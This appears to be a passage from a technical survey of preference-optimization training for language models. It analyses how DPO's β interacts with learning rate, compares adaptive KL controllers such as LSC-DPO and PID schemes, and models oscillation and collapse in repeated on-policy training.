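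The same arithmetic applies to ordinary classifiers. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that multiply their outputs by a constant β before the softmax. Early in training, learning curves for different β coincided when plotted against ηβ² times the number of steps. However, the best learning rate for an image classifier scaled as 1/β, which keeps ηβ constant rather than ηβ².

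β resembles a gain only while z is near zero. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, make this point about SimPO, leaving aside its offset γ. If the policy ranks a pair correctly by 0.5 nats per token, raising β from 5 to 10 cuts the weight βσ(−z) from 0.38 to 0.07. If it ranks the pair wrongly by the same amount, the weight rises from 4.6 to 9.9. Doubling the learning rate would double the push on both pairs.

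### A stopping condition with three regimes

Kruzhilov assumes that updates on a pair become negligible once the weight βσ(−βΔ) falls to some value τ (unrelated to IPO's coefficient). Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), the condition βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives exp(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and the margin stops at

Δ_stop = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

The weight is largest at the start of training, where it equals β/2. If β is below 2τ, even this weight is too small to move the policy away from the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, raising β increases both the logarithm and the denominator. With v = β/τ − 1, setting the derivative to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59. The margin is therefore largest at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it reaches 0.28/τ. Beyond that it declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β, and a larger β again keeps the policy closer to the reference.

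The tolerance τ stands for everything that ends progress, including noise, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. If d is the smallest margin step that counts as progress, then τ = d/(ηg²), and the dead zone is the range where ηβ is below 2d/g². A larger learning rate therefore shrinks the range of β in the dead zone.

### The sweep on HelpSteer3

The main test used plain stochastic gradient descent to train Qwen3-4B, with LoRA, on 36,299 preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Training lasted six epochs with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. At the first logged step, the average gradient size divided by β was constant to within about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range of β, from 0.0005 to 0.01. This confirms that the gradient scales with β, but the chain rule guarantees that scaling when the policy equals the reference, so it is not much of a test.

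The KL measurements are more informative. Validation KL fell from 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 to 0.54 at β = 0.01, consistent with the usual reading of β, but it was only 0.04 at β = 0.0005. In a denser sweep, KL peaked between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 6 × 10⁻⁴. At that τ, the dead zone extends to β = 0.0012, and the largest possible margin is about 460 nats.

The table compares the measurements with the stopping formula and with a calculation that doesn't require τ. That calculation evaluates Xu and colleagues' exact gradient-flow solution for DPO at the time t that these runs reached, where t is g² times the sum of the learning rates. Kruzhilov's initial estimate of g ≈ 250, from the average gradient over a batch, gives a t of about 57,000.

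| β | Stopping formula, τ = 6 × 10⁻⁴ (nats) | Gradient flow at t = 57,000 (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 55 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 68 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 162 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 152 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 77 | 22 | 0.07 |
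| 0.3 | 21 | 28 | 12 | 0.01 |

The stopping formula describes a single pair and overestimates the average over validation pairs, so Kruzhilov fits a scale factor of 0.35 and a τ of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. The scaled formula stays within about 40 per cent of the measured means from β = 0.0015 upwards. That is a reasonable match over a 200-fold range of β, but it only checks consistency and doesn't test a prediction, because both values were fitted to the same measurements.

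The evidence for the dead zone is weaker. At β = 0.001, inside the zone, the KL reached 0.35, higher than at β = 0.02. Gradient flow predicts margins close to the measured ones for the two smallest values of β, which suggests that these runs were still moving slowly when training ended. Minibatch noise is unlikely to explain the stall because it enters through the same gradient and is scaled by β just as the signal is.

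A peak in β does not require a threshold either. At any fixed t, gradient flow produces its largest margin where z = 2, at β ≈ 2.9/√t. This predicts a peak at 0.012 for these runs, more than four times the observed value. One reason for the mismatch may be that the calculation treats g as constant. In Kruzhilov's logs, the estimate of g rose from about 250 to 360 within the first epoch. Sweeps of different lengths could help separate the explanations. If the peak appears because training ends too soon, longer training should move it to a smaller β, whereas a fixed noise floor would leave it in place.

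Under either explanation, the factor β accounts for why the loss can stay near 0.69 and the policy near the reference when someone chooses a tiny β to give the policy more freedom. This factor may also explain why practitioners describe β in opposite ways. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) calls β "a gain on the preference signal" but reports that a larger β led to smaller edits of molecules. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) associates a small β with a weak signal and a large β with overly aggressive updates, although accuracy differed little across its sweep. These descriptions could fit opposite sides of the peak, but molecular similarity and accuracy are poor measures of distance from the reference.

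### Equal losses, different policies

A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a DPO loss of 0.313. The loss therefore cannot show how far a policy has moved unless β is the same in every run. Kruzhilov demonstrated this with pairs of runs that had the same ηβ. The table lists their validation results after six epochs, with the smaller β first.

| Dataset and model | β | DPO loss | KL per token |
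|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.06 / 1.33 |

The difference affected the quality of the answers. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a GPT-4 model. For the first pair of runs, the length-controlled win rate on this benchmark was 49 per cent at β = 0.01 and 62 per cent at β = 0.02.

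When two runs have the same ηβ but different β, z initially moves faster in the run with the larger β, so their loss curves differ at first. That run also saturates sooner, and the other catches up. In Kruzhilov's account, both stop at the same z because the stopping condition, ηβσ(−z)g² = d, contains η and β only as a product. Conflicting labels could also make both runs stop at the same z, since they create an equilibrium at a z that depends on neither η nor β. The slower run does not always catch up. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier dataset, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during training, and the training losses stayed apart.

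Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, provide independent evidence that the loss is a poor guide to choosing settings. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with AdamW over a grid of learning rates and β values. The settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 is the worst. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst in the grid.

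Incomparable values of β are only part of the problem, because even when Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates separately within each β, the rank correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. They recommend tuning the learning rate and β together on the target model and dataset. No single value of ηβ seems to work everywhere. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other, and the two settings differed sixteenfold in ηβ.

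### The centered-softplus loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value of the DPO loss and divide by β:

L_cs = (1/β) log[(1 + exp(−βΔ))/2] = (L_DPO − log 2)/β.

For any positive β, this centered-softplus loss ranks policies exactly as DPO does. Its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β. The learning rate therefore sets how fast the margin grows at first, and β sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With the same kind of stopping condition, σ(−βΔ) = τ, the final margin is (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which has no dead zone or peak as β varies. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, whose gradient is constant.

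The new loss also distinguishes runs that the DPO loss does not. In a three-epoch version of the first UltraFeedback comparison, its final training values were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02. But it does not change the optimum. Under plain gradient descent, it reproduces a DPO run, up to numerical error, if its learning rate is β times the DPO learning rate. In eight paired HelpSteer3 runs, AlpacaEval 2 win rates did not differ significantly (54.7 per cent for DPO and 55.5 per cent for the new loss).

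The separation is also incomplete. The curvature of the loss with respect to Δ can be as large as β/4, so β still affects how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

### Why a stall is not an instability

AdamW greatly reduces the effect of β on step size. It divides each update by the typical gradient size, which cancels a common factor β unless β is so small that the constant in the denominator matters. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, the constant begins to dominate at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF. Typical values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far higher, so a run with AdamW that stalls at β = 0.1 probably does so for another reason. Losses at different values of β are still not comparable, because that follows from the loss function, not the optimizer.

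Even under plain gradient descent, the dead zone is far from instability. Near z = 0, the loop gain for a pair is approximately ηβ²g²/4, and the stability limit is 2. With g ≈ 250 and the peak learning rate of the HelpSteer3 sweep, the loop gain is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.0005, 2 × 10⁻⁵ at the peak of the sweep and 0.28 at β = 0.3. The true values are probably higher, because gradients from different pairs partly cancel in the batch average used to estimate g, but the stalled run still has by far the largest stability margin.

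A stalled run needs a larger learning rate, which would make an unstable run worse. A late rise in gradient size is not enough to distinguish a stalled run from an unstable one. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the run at β = 0.002 overtook the one at β = 0.01 in both gradient size and KL after the third epoch. The smaller β had made its pairs saturate later, so they were still producing sizeable gradients when the other run's gradients had begun to fade.

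## The view that training should be regulated by a controller

When β and the learning rate are fixed, the developer can find out how far the policy drifts only by running the training. A controller that adjusts β can correct the drift during the run. Researchers have used such controllers since 2019 in RLHF, where β multiplies an explicit KL penalty. More recent methods apply the idea to DPO, where β is part of the loss but does not multiply a separate penalty.

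### Controllers on the KL divergence

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence originated in optimal control, and Ziegler and colleagues were among those who brought it to language models. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), also made β adaptive. After each batch, the method computes the relative error e = (KL − target)/target, limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and sets

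β ← β(1 + κe), with κ = 0.1.

The limit on e means that β can change by at most 2 per cent per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, but a control engineer could equally call it integral control, because each correction multiplies the previous value and log β therefore accumulates all past errors. As a result, β keeps moving until the error is zero. This can also cause overshoot, because β keeps rising as long as the KL is above its target, even if the KL is already falling.

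A simple mathematical model shows how slow adaptation by the policy can cause oscillation. When the policy is close to the reference, the KL of the optimal policy is proportional to 1/β², so a 1 per cent rise in β lowers it by 2 per cent. If the policy adapted fully between batches, a controller with gain κ = 0.1 would multiply a small error in the KL by 1 − 2κ = 0.8 at each update, and the KL would settle smoothly. If the policy takes about 100 batches to adapt, the same controller makes the KL oscillate with a period of about 140 batches, and the amplitude roughly halves each cycle.

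A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. The derivative term damps oscillations by starting to correct while the error is still growing. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used one to train an agent that answers questions about images and videos. With I as the running sum of errors, the rule is

β ← β[1 + 0.30e + 0.05I + 0.10(e − e_prev)],

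with a target of 0.15 for the average KL per token. Zhou chose these gains to keep the rise time below 200 steps and the overshoot below 10 per cent. Some overshoot is unavoidable with this rule, since any nonzero I keeps β moving even when the error is zero. Zhou caps I at 5, where it alone raises β by 25 per cent per step, and the KL has to spend some time below its target before I returns to zero. While the agent adapted to test questions, its median KL was 0.16 and its 95th percentile 0.19, inside the intended range of 0.10 to 0.20. In that phase, though, the reference was a running average of the policy, so the controller limited the speed of the drift and not its total size.

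Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a controller in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* because they were comparing models of 0.6 to 405 billion parameters, and a fixed coefficient would have let some sizes drift further than others. Their target was also 0.15, with gains of 5, 0.01 and 50 and a floor of 0.05 on the coefficient. They smoothed the derivative term heavily and let it act only when the KL was rising.

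In five runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median coefficient was between 0.09 and 0.20. In one run, the coefficient ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, while in the other four it never exceeded 0.47. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the tracking as free of oscillation and overshoot, but with a proportional gain of 5, a coefficient of 7.76 probably means that the KL in that run briefly exceeded 1 nat. The controller made the comparison between sizes fairer, but the main findings also held with a fixed coefficient.

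### Adjusting DPO from its own margin

DPO already computes every pair's margin, so a controller can use it without extra computation. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets one β per batch, raising it in proportion to the difference between the batch's mean margin and a running average, and also filters out pairs with unusual margins. Batches with larger margins get a larger β, so the rule amplifies the differences between batches in z = βΔ. It also doesn't hold the margin at any particular level, because the running average follows the policy. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that a single β is a compromise for a batch that mixes easy and hard pairs, and that the linear rule can be unstable. Without a floor, the rule can make β negative.

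*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) chooses β separately for each preference pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly lower value, β/(1 + ε), or a slightly higher one, β/(1 − ε). Training extra models for this would take too much compute, so the method extrapolates at each token from the logits, the raw scores that enter the softmax. For the lower β, it takes (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's, and for the higher β it reverses the sign of ε. If the lower β would separate the pair better and the higher β worse, the pair trains with the lower value. In the opposite case it trains with the higher value, and otherwise β stays the same. The next batch starts from the average of the chosen values.

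For small ε, one can differentiate this test and write it in terms of the margin. A pair gets the lower β when

Δ > K⁺ − K⁻,

where K⁺ and K⁻ are the KL divergences between policy and reference, summed over the token positions of the preferred and the rejected response. If the policy has drifted equally on both, the test is simply whether the margin is positive. ε-DPO therefore tends to lower β as pairs are learned, whereas β-DPO raises it for batches with large margins. It also has no target that would tell β when to stop. If every pair passed the test at ε = 0.01, β would fall a hundredfold in about 460 steps.

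*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps β fixed and uses the margin to control how much each pair influences the update. After a warm-up, the method mixes the loss on a limited number of pairs to weaken updates that conflict with the preference direction the policy has learned so far. It also reduces the contribution of pairs with very high losses. In tests on a safety dataset with four base models, it was more robust than DPO, especially when the experimenters flipped some labels. But the updates from mislabelled pairs also give DPO a finite equilibrium on noisy data, so weakening them should let margins grow further. And if the policy has learned a wrong preference early on, the method may discount the correct labels that contradict it.

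A feedback controller must also adjust β in the right direction, and published accounts differ on whether raising β increases or reduces drift from the reference. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, states that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, but the slow loop of Chai's controller raises β when the KL exceeds its target. If the statement were right, that loop would create positive feedback, with drift raising β and the higher β causing more drift. The sweep by Kruzhilov described above suggests that raising β can have either effect under plain gradient descent, depending on which side of the peak β lies.

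Chai reports that judges preferred the controlled model's answers to those of a model with constant β in 86 per cent of comparisons, but this is weak evidence that feedback helps. The constant β was 0.2, the largest of three values tried, so a larger constant might have done better. Chai's fast loop can raise β several-fold on batches with high entropy. The runs also used only about 300 pairs, 120 steps and one random seed.

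### The LSC-DPO update

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, go furthest in treating DPO as a control problem. The quantity they regulate is the factor σ(−z) in the DPO gradient, which they call the learning signal. Their controller holds it near a target by holding z near a value z\*. For z\* = 0.4, the target signal is 0.401. If m is the mean margin Δ of the current batch, each step sets

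β ← β · exp(−κ(βm − z\*)).

When βm is too large, β falls, and when βm is too small, β rises. The exponential keeps β positive.

For a given positive m, the only equilibrium is β = z\*/m. To test its stability, let x = log β, so that the update becomes

x ← x − κ(eˣm − z\*).

The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − κeˣm. At the equilibrium eˣm equals z\*, so the derivative is 1 − κz\*, and m drops out. Each step multiplies a small error in log β by this factor. The loop gain is κz\*, and the controller is stable when

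0 < κz\* < 2.

The main experiments used κ = 0.1. With z\* = 0.4, the error factor is 0.96, so an error halves in about 17 steps. The stability limit is κ = 5, which gives a margin of 50. With κ = 8, the factor is −2.2, and a small error flips sign and more than doubles at each step. Above the limit, β stays bounded because a large β produces a very strong correction. Iterating the full rule at κ = 8 with a constant m gives a rough three-step cycle in which βm is about 1.1, then 0.004, then 0.1.

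Qu and colleagues tested this limit with Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses. At κ = 0.01, the signal often fell below its target and recovered slowly. Values from 0.3 to 1 kept it close to the target. At κ = 5 the fluctuations became much larger, and at κ = 8 the controller no longer tracked the target reliably. This is a better test than most in this literature because the theory predicts the limit from κ and z\* alone, without fitting anything to the runs.

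In real training m changes from step to step, and the equilibrium z\*/m moves with it. Qu and colleagues prove that if log m changes by at most δ per step and the controller starts close enough, the error in log β after n steps is at most

ρⁿ · (initial error) + δ/(1 − ρ),

for some ρ between |1 − κz\*| and 1. The initial error dies away, and a lag proportional to δ remains. Suppose m grows by 1 per cent per step. To keep up, β has to fall by 1 per cent per step, which at κ = 0.1 happens only when βm exceeds z\* by 0.1. The scaled margin then settles at 0.5 instead of 0.4.

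The proof also requires m to be positive, but m may not be positive early in training. If m were zero, the rule would raise β by 4 per cent per step at these settings. LSC-DPO therefore keeps β constant until the signal falls to a threshold, usually between 0.40 and 0.45. In one logged run, control began at step 84.

### Benchmark results

Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback with AdamW, starting from β = 0.01. On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 22.7 per cent for Llama3-8B, compared with 19.2 for DPO, and 22.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B, compared with 17.2 for DPO. The best of the other methods reached 19.7 and 19.4. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, LSC-DPO beat DPO by 0.3 and 0.2 points.

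Each win rate has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points, which covers the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs. The win rate's sensitivity to z\* suggests that this variation may be large. For Qwen3-8B, moving z\* from 0.35 to 0.40 lowered the win rate from 22.1 to 18.9 per cent, and most of the gain over DPO disappeared. For Llama3-8B, a z\* of 0.20 gave 4.3 per cent, below the 6.8 per cent of the model before preference training. The main results use the best z\* for each model. Qu and colleagues had already narrowed the range to between 0.35 and 0.45 on other data, which limits the selection effect but doesn't remove it.

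A falling β could help without any feedback, so Qu and colleagues also tried schedules fixed in advance, with the same first and last β as the LSC-DPO run. On Llama3-8B, the cosine schedule scored 19.1, the linear one 19.7 and the exponential one 20.3, against 22.7 with feedback. These results suggest that the path β takes between those endpoints matters. They do not fully isolate the effect of feedback, because the controller also produces a good path. Replaying the recorded β values in a new run with the controller switched off would separate the effect of the path from that of feedback.

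If the controller's final state were all that mattered, the starting value of β would be irrelevant. It still mattered a good deal, as the win rates for Llama3-8B show:

| Initial β | DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO | LSC-DPO, adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 22.7 | – |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 19.7 |

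Runs with a large initial β lose their learning signal quickly, before the controller can correct it. For the last column, Qu and colleagues totalled the signal lost in this early phase relative to the run at β = 0.01, then lowered z\* to spread that amount over the remaining steps. At an initial β of 0.80, for example, this lowered the target to 0.324. The adjustment recovers much of the loss, so the path to the target affects the result as well as the target itself.

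Gradient measurements of the "learning signal" are mixed. The curvature factor, σ(z)σ(−z), is 0.25 at z = 0 and falls as z grows. The gradient norms are averages before clipping.

| Method | Curvature factor, steps 1–83 | Gradient norm, steps 1–83 | Curvature factor, after step 83 | Gradient norm, after step 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24993 | 29.9 | 0.23724 | 90.3 |
| LSC-DPO | 0.24993 | 29.9 | 0.24371 | 73.4 |

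The two runs are nearly identical until control begins. After that, LSC-DPO keeps a higher signal, but its gradient is 19 per cent smaller. Qu and colleagues conclude that the method does not work simply by enlarging gradients. The gradient is probably smaller because it also contains β, which the controller has lowered. Converting the curvature factors back into signals suggests that β averaged about three quarters of its initial value, if the margin gradients were the same in both runs.

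In the DPO run, the signal fell by about a fifth while the gradient norm tripled. Because β was constant, the batch's margin gradient must have grown nearly fourfold. The signal is therefore a poor measure of how strongly training pushes the policy, and a controller that stabilises the signal leaves most of the change in gradient norm unregulated.

### Closing the loop through the policy

The stability proof takes the sequence of margins as given. But in training, β changes the updates, which change the policy and therefore the next margins. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the controller tracks its target, not that the policy converges.

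The simplest way to include the policy is to freeze the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters (its Jacobian) at its current value. The mean margin then follows the same equation as in the analysis of DPO,

dm/dt = βσ(−βm),

except that β now varies. If the controller works perfectly, βm = z\*, so β = z\*/m and

dm/dt = z\*σ(−z\*)/m.

The numerator is constant, about 0.16 for z\* = 0.4. Multiplying both sides by m and integrating gives

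m² = m₀² + 2z\*σ(−z\*)(t − t₀),

where m₀ is the margin when control begins at time t₀. The margin therefore grows like √t, faster than the log t of DPO with a constant β, and β falls like 1/√t. The quantity under control is stable, but the policy's drift has no bound.

The tracking theorem cannot reveal this drift. Under √t growth, log m rises at a rate of 1/(2t), so over time the equilibrium moves more slowly and the controller follows it more closely. Recorded values of z or σ(−z) would look well regulated throughout the run.

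The next table compares the two laws for an initial β of 0.01, with control starting when z reaches 0.4.

| Time t | DPO margin (nats) | LSC-DPO margin (nats) | LSC-DPO β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 66 | 62 | 0.0064 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 176 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 457 | 565 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000,000 | 690 | 1,791 | 0.0002 |

LSC-DPO has the smaller margin at first, because lowering β slows the updates before it prevents them from saturating. Its margin overtakes DPO's at a time of about 430,000. The DPO run on Llama3-8B ended with a signal of 0.343, which corresponds to a time of about 16,000 in this mathematical model, so one epoch of LSC-DPO should leave the policy no further from the reference than DPO does. Both laws assume gradient flow, however, and margins could grow faster under either method with AdamW, which largely cancels changes in gradient size.

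With noisy labels, feedback on β removes an equilibrium that DPO with a constant β would have. If a tenth of the labels on each pair are reversed, DPO with β = 0.01 has an equilibrium at a margin of 220 nats, where z = 2.2. LSC-DPO holds z at 0.4, so the labels still push the margin up. The controller lowers β in response, which moves the equilibrium for the current β further away. The margin again grows like √t, at a somewhat lower rate.

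Reversing the sign of the controller would not bound the margin on a pair with a hard label, because β changes how fast an isolated margin grows but cannot make it shrink. To pull the policy back, a DPO controller would have to adjust something else, such as the target of the IPO loss or the amount of label smoothing.

Supporters of controllers reply that benchmark results improve anyway. Preference training typically lasts about one epoch, and the harm a control law does after a time of 430,000 has little bearing on a run that ends at 16,000. Bounded drift also doesn't guarantee quality, since IPO's drift is bounded but it scored only 8.6 and 14.9 on AlpacaEval 2 in the same comparison. LSC-DPO averaged 65.5 and 74.1 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, almost exactly the same as DPO, so its higher win rates came without a visible loss of general ability.

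This is a good defence of LSC-DPO as a training method for short runs, but it does not extend the stability proof to the policy. The benchmark evidence also rests heavily on AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues did not evaluate LSC-DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, though they used it with a newer judge to test published models from the SimPO study. Every preference-trained model in that test scored lower than it had before preference training. The DPO model, for instance, fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

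### When the KL penalty stops pulling

Controllers in RLHF do have a force that pulls the policy back, but it can vanish where it is most needed. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model answers with probability p = σ(v), where v is a learned score and v₀ its value in the reference, the gradient of the objective with respect to v is

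p(1 − p)[s − β(v − v₀)],

where s is the expected score for answering. The first term in the bracket comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both carry the factor p(1 − p), which vanishes as the model stops answering.

Suppose the reference answers 88 per cent of questions, so v₀ is about 2. At p = 0.5, the KL penalty pulls v back with a force of 0.5β. At p = 0.00002, v is more than six times as far from v₀, but the force is about 0.00026β, some 2,000 times weaker. The measured KL does not show how far v has moved either, because it levels off at 2.1 nats, the KL between a model that never answers and the reference.

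A controller near this state has lost most of its control authority (its ability to influence the system). The pull remains weak unless β becomes very large. Meanwhile, an integral term would accumulate a large error, which could make β far too high if the policy recovered. The controller therefore has to act while p is still moderate, but Ziegler and colleagues' rule can raise β by only 22 per cent in ten batches.

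Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything loses points on average. In all three seeds, the model collapsed within ten steps, with its median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions falling from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. At the end of training, the reward gradient had a norm of zero and the KL gradient had a norm below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a matched run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering, and its reward gradient had a norm of 108.

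These norms were measured on a policy that had already collapsed, so they confirm that the pull is absent there but do not show how it faded. The setting is also a special case in which the model chooses between answering and refusing at the first token. The theory requires that questions share parameters, since otherwise learning to refuse hard questions would not make the model refuse easy ones. The collapse is also not always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again.

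Che and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF penalises KL(π ‖ π₀), which stays finite when the policy stops giving a response that the reference model gives. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), grows without limit in that case. They show that with this reverse penalty, the probability of answering cannot fall below a level roughly proportional to β, so raising β would still affect a nearly collapsed policy.

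## The view that instability comes from models trained on their own outputs

The slowest feedback loop arises when developers train a policy in rounds, each time on new responses from its current version. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) model this process as a dynamical system with one step per round and derive conditions under which it settles, oscillates or collapses.

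### The repeated-training map

They work mainly with IPO, whose optimum has a closed form even when no reward function fits the preferences. Take one prompt with a finite list of responses. Let P be the matrix whose entry P_ij is the probability that raters prefer response i to response j, and let s be the distribution from which developers draw the responses to compare. A full round of IPO then gives

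πᵢ ∝ π₀,ᵢ · exp(B(Ps)ᵢ).

(Ps)ᵢ is the average win rate of response i against responses drawn from s. The update strength B is the reciprocal of IPO's coefficient τ, so τ = 0.1 means B = 10. A larger B means a weaker pull toward the reference. Because a response's score depends on which responses it is compared with, the choice of s affects the optimum even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed s guarantees the highest probability for a response that beats every other one.

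In repeated training, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source q. The reference follows the policy with weight α. Up to a normalising constant, the next policy is

log πₜ₊₁ = α log πₜ + (1 − α) log π₀ + B·P(λπₜ + (1 − λ)q).

The current policy appears twice on the right-hand side, once through the reference and once through the data. With α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and with α = 1 each policy becomes the reference for the next round. The map assumes that preference probabilities are exact, that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, and that each round runs to its optimum.

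### Cyclic preferences and oscillation

Suppose raters prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability ½ + a, as in rock-paper-scissors. If π₀ and q are uniform, the uniform policy is an equilibrium, because every response wins half its comparisons.

To test its stability, let x be a small deviation of the three log-probabilities, with entries that sum to zero. The softmax turns x into a change of x/3 in the probabilities. Let A be the matrix P with ½ subtracted from every entry. It rotates such a change by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by √3a. The deviation therefore follows

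xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + (Bλ/3)Axₜ,

and the eigenvalues are

α ± iBλa/√3.

The real part comes from the moving reference and the imaginary part from the on-policy data. The equilibrium is unstable when the squared size of the eigenvalues exceeds one:

α² + a²B²λ²/3 > 1.

When α = 0.5, λ = 1 and a = 0.4 (nine raters in ten agree on each comparison), the condition becomes 0.25 + 0.0533B² > 1, so oscillation begins at B = 3.75. At that value the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.866i. Their angle is 60 degrees, so the policy completes a cycle in six rounds. At B = 2.5 the stability margin is 1.5. At B = 5 a small deviation grows by 26 per cent per round until the softmax saturates. Because α is below 1, the fixed part of the reference keeps the log-probability ratios finite, so the cycle stays bounded.

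Chen and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting policy, for any preference matrix, when

α + (Bλ/2)‖A‖ < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the example ‖A‖ is 0.69, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for B below about 1.44.

For B between 1.44 and 3.75, the eigenvalues show that the uniform policy attracts nearby policies, but the theorem does not rule out a cycle that starts further away. The proof adds the effects of the reference and the data as if they could point in the same direction, but in exact rock-paper-scissors A always rotates by 90 degrees. Repeating the proof with that fact gives global convergence when (√3/2)aBλ < 1 − α², which here means B below 2.17. Between 2.17 and 3.75, only local stability is certain. Iterating the map at B = 3.5, from a policy that gives one response 91 per cent probability, shrinks the deviation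 in log-probabilities by two-thirds within five rounds, which suggests convergence but does not prove it.

The following table gives the limits on B for other values of α, again with λ = 1 and a = 0.4.

| Reference weight α | General theorem guarantees convergence below | Sharper bound for this cycle | Oscillation begins at | Rounds per cycle at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 4.33 | 4 |
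| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.17 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.89 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 44 |

At α = 1, any positive on-policy share makes the equilibrium unstable, however small B is. When B is small, the cycle is slow. With B = 0.5, it takes about 55 rounds, and each cycle enlarges the deviation by less than 50%. A team that trains for three or four rounds would see only a steady drift.

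Ordinary settings are well inside the unstable region. With τ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and fully on-policy data, majorities of 65 per cent around the cycle are enough to cause oscillation. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each round reaches its optimum. If a round starts at the current policy and covers only a share f of the distance to the optimum, measured in log-probabilities, the eigenvalues become 1 − f + f(α ± iBλa/√3). For B = 10 and the other values above, the equilibrium is stable when f is below 0.18. Stopping each round early therefore damps the oscillation, except at α = 1, where no positive f is small enough to make the equilibrium stable.

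### Ordered preferences and collapse

When raters agree on a ranking, the same map produces entropy collapse instead of a cycle. The simplest case has two responses, of which raters prefer the first with probability ½ + b. The first response then has a win rate b higher than the second, whichever rivals the developers sample. The log-ratio r = log(π₁/π₂) follows

rₜ₊₁ = αrₜ + (1 − α)r₀ + Bb,

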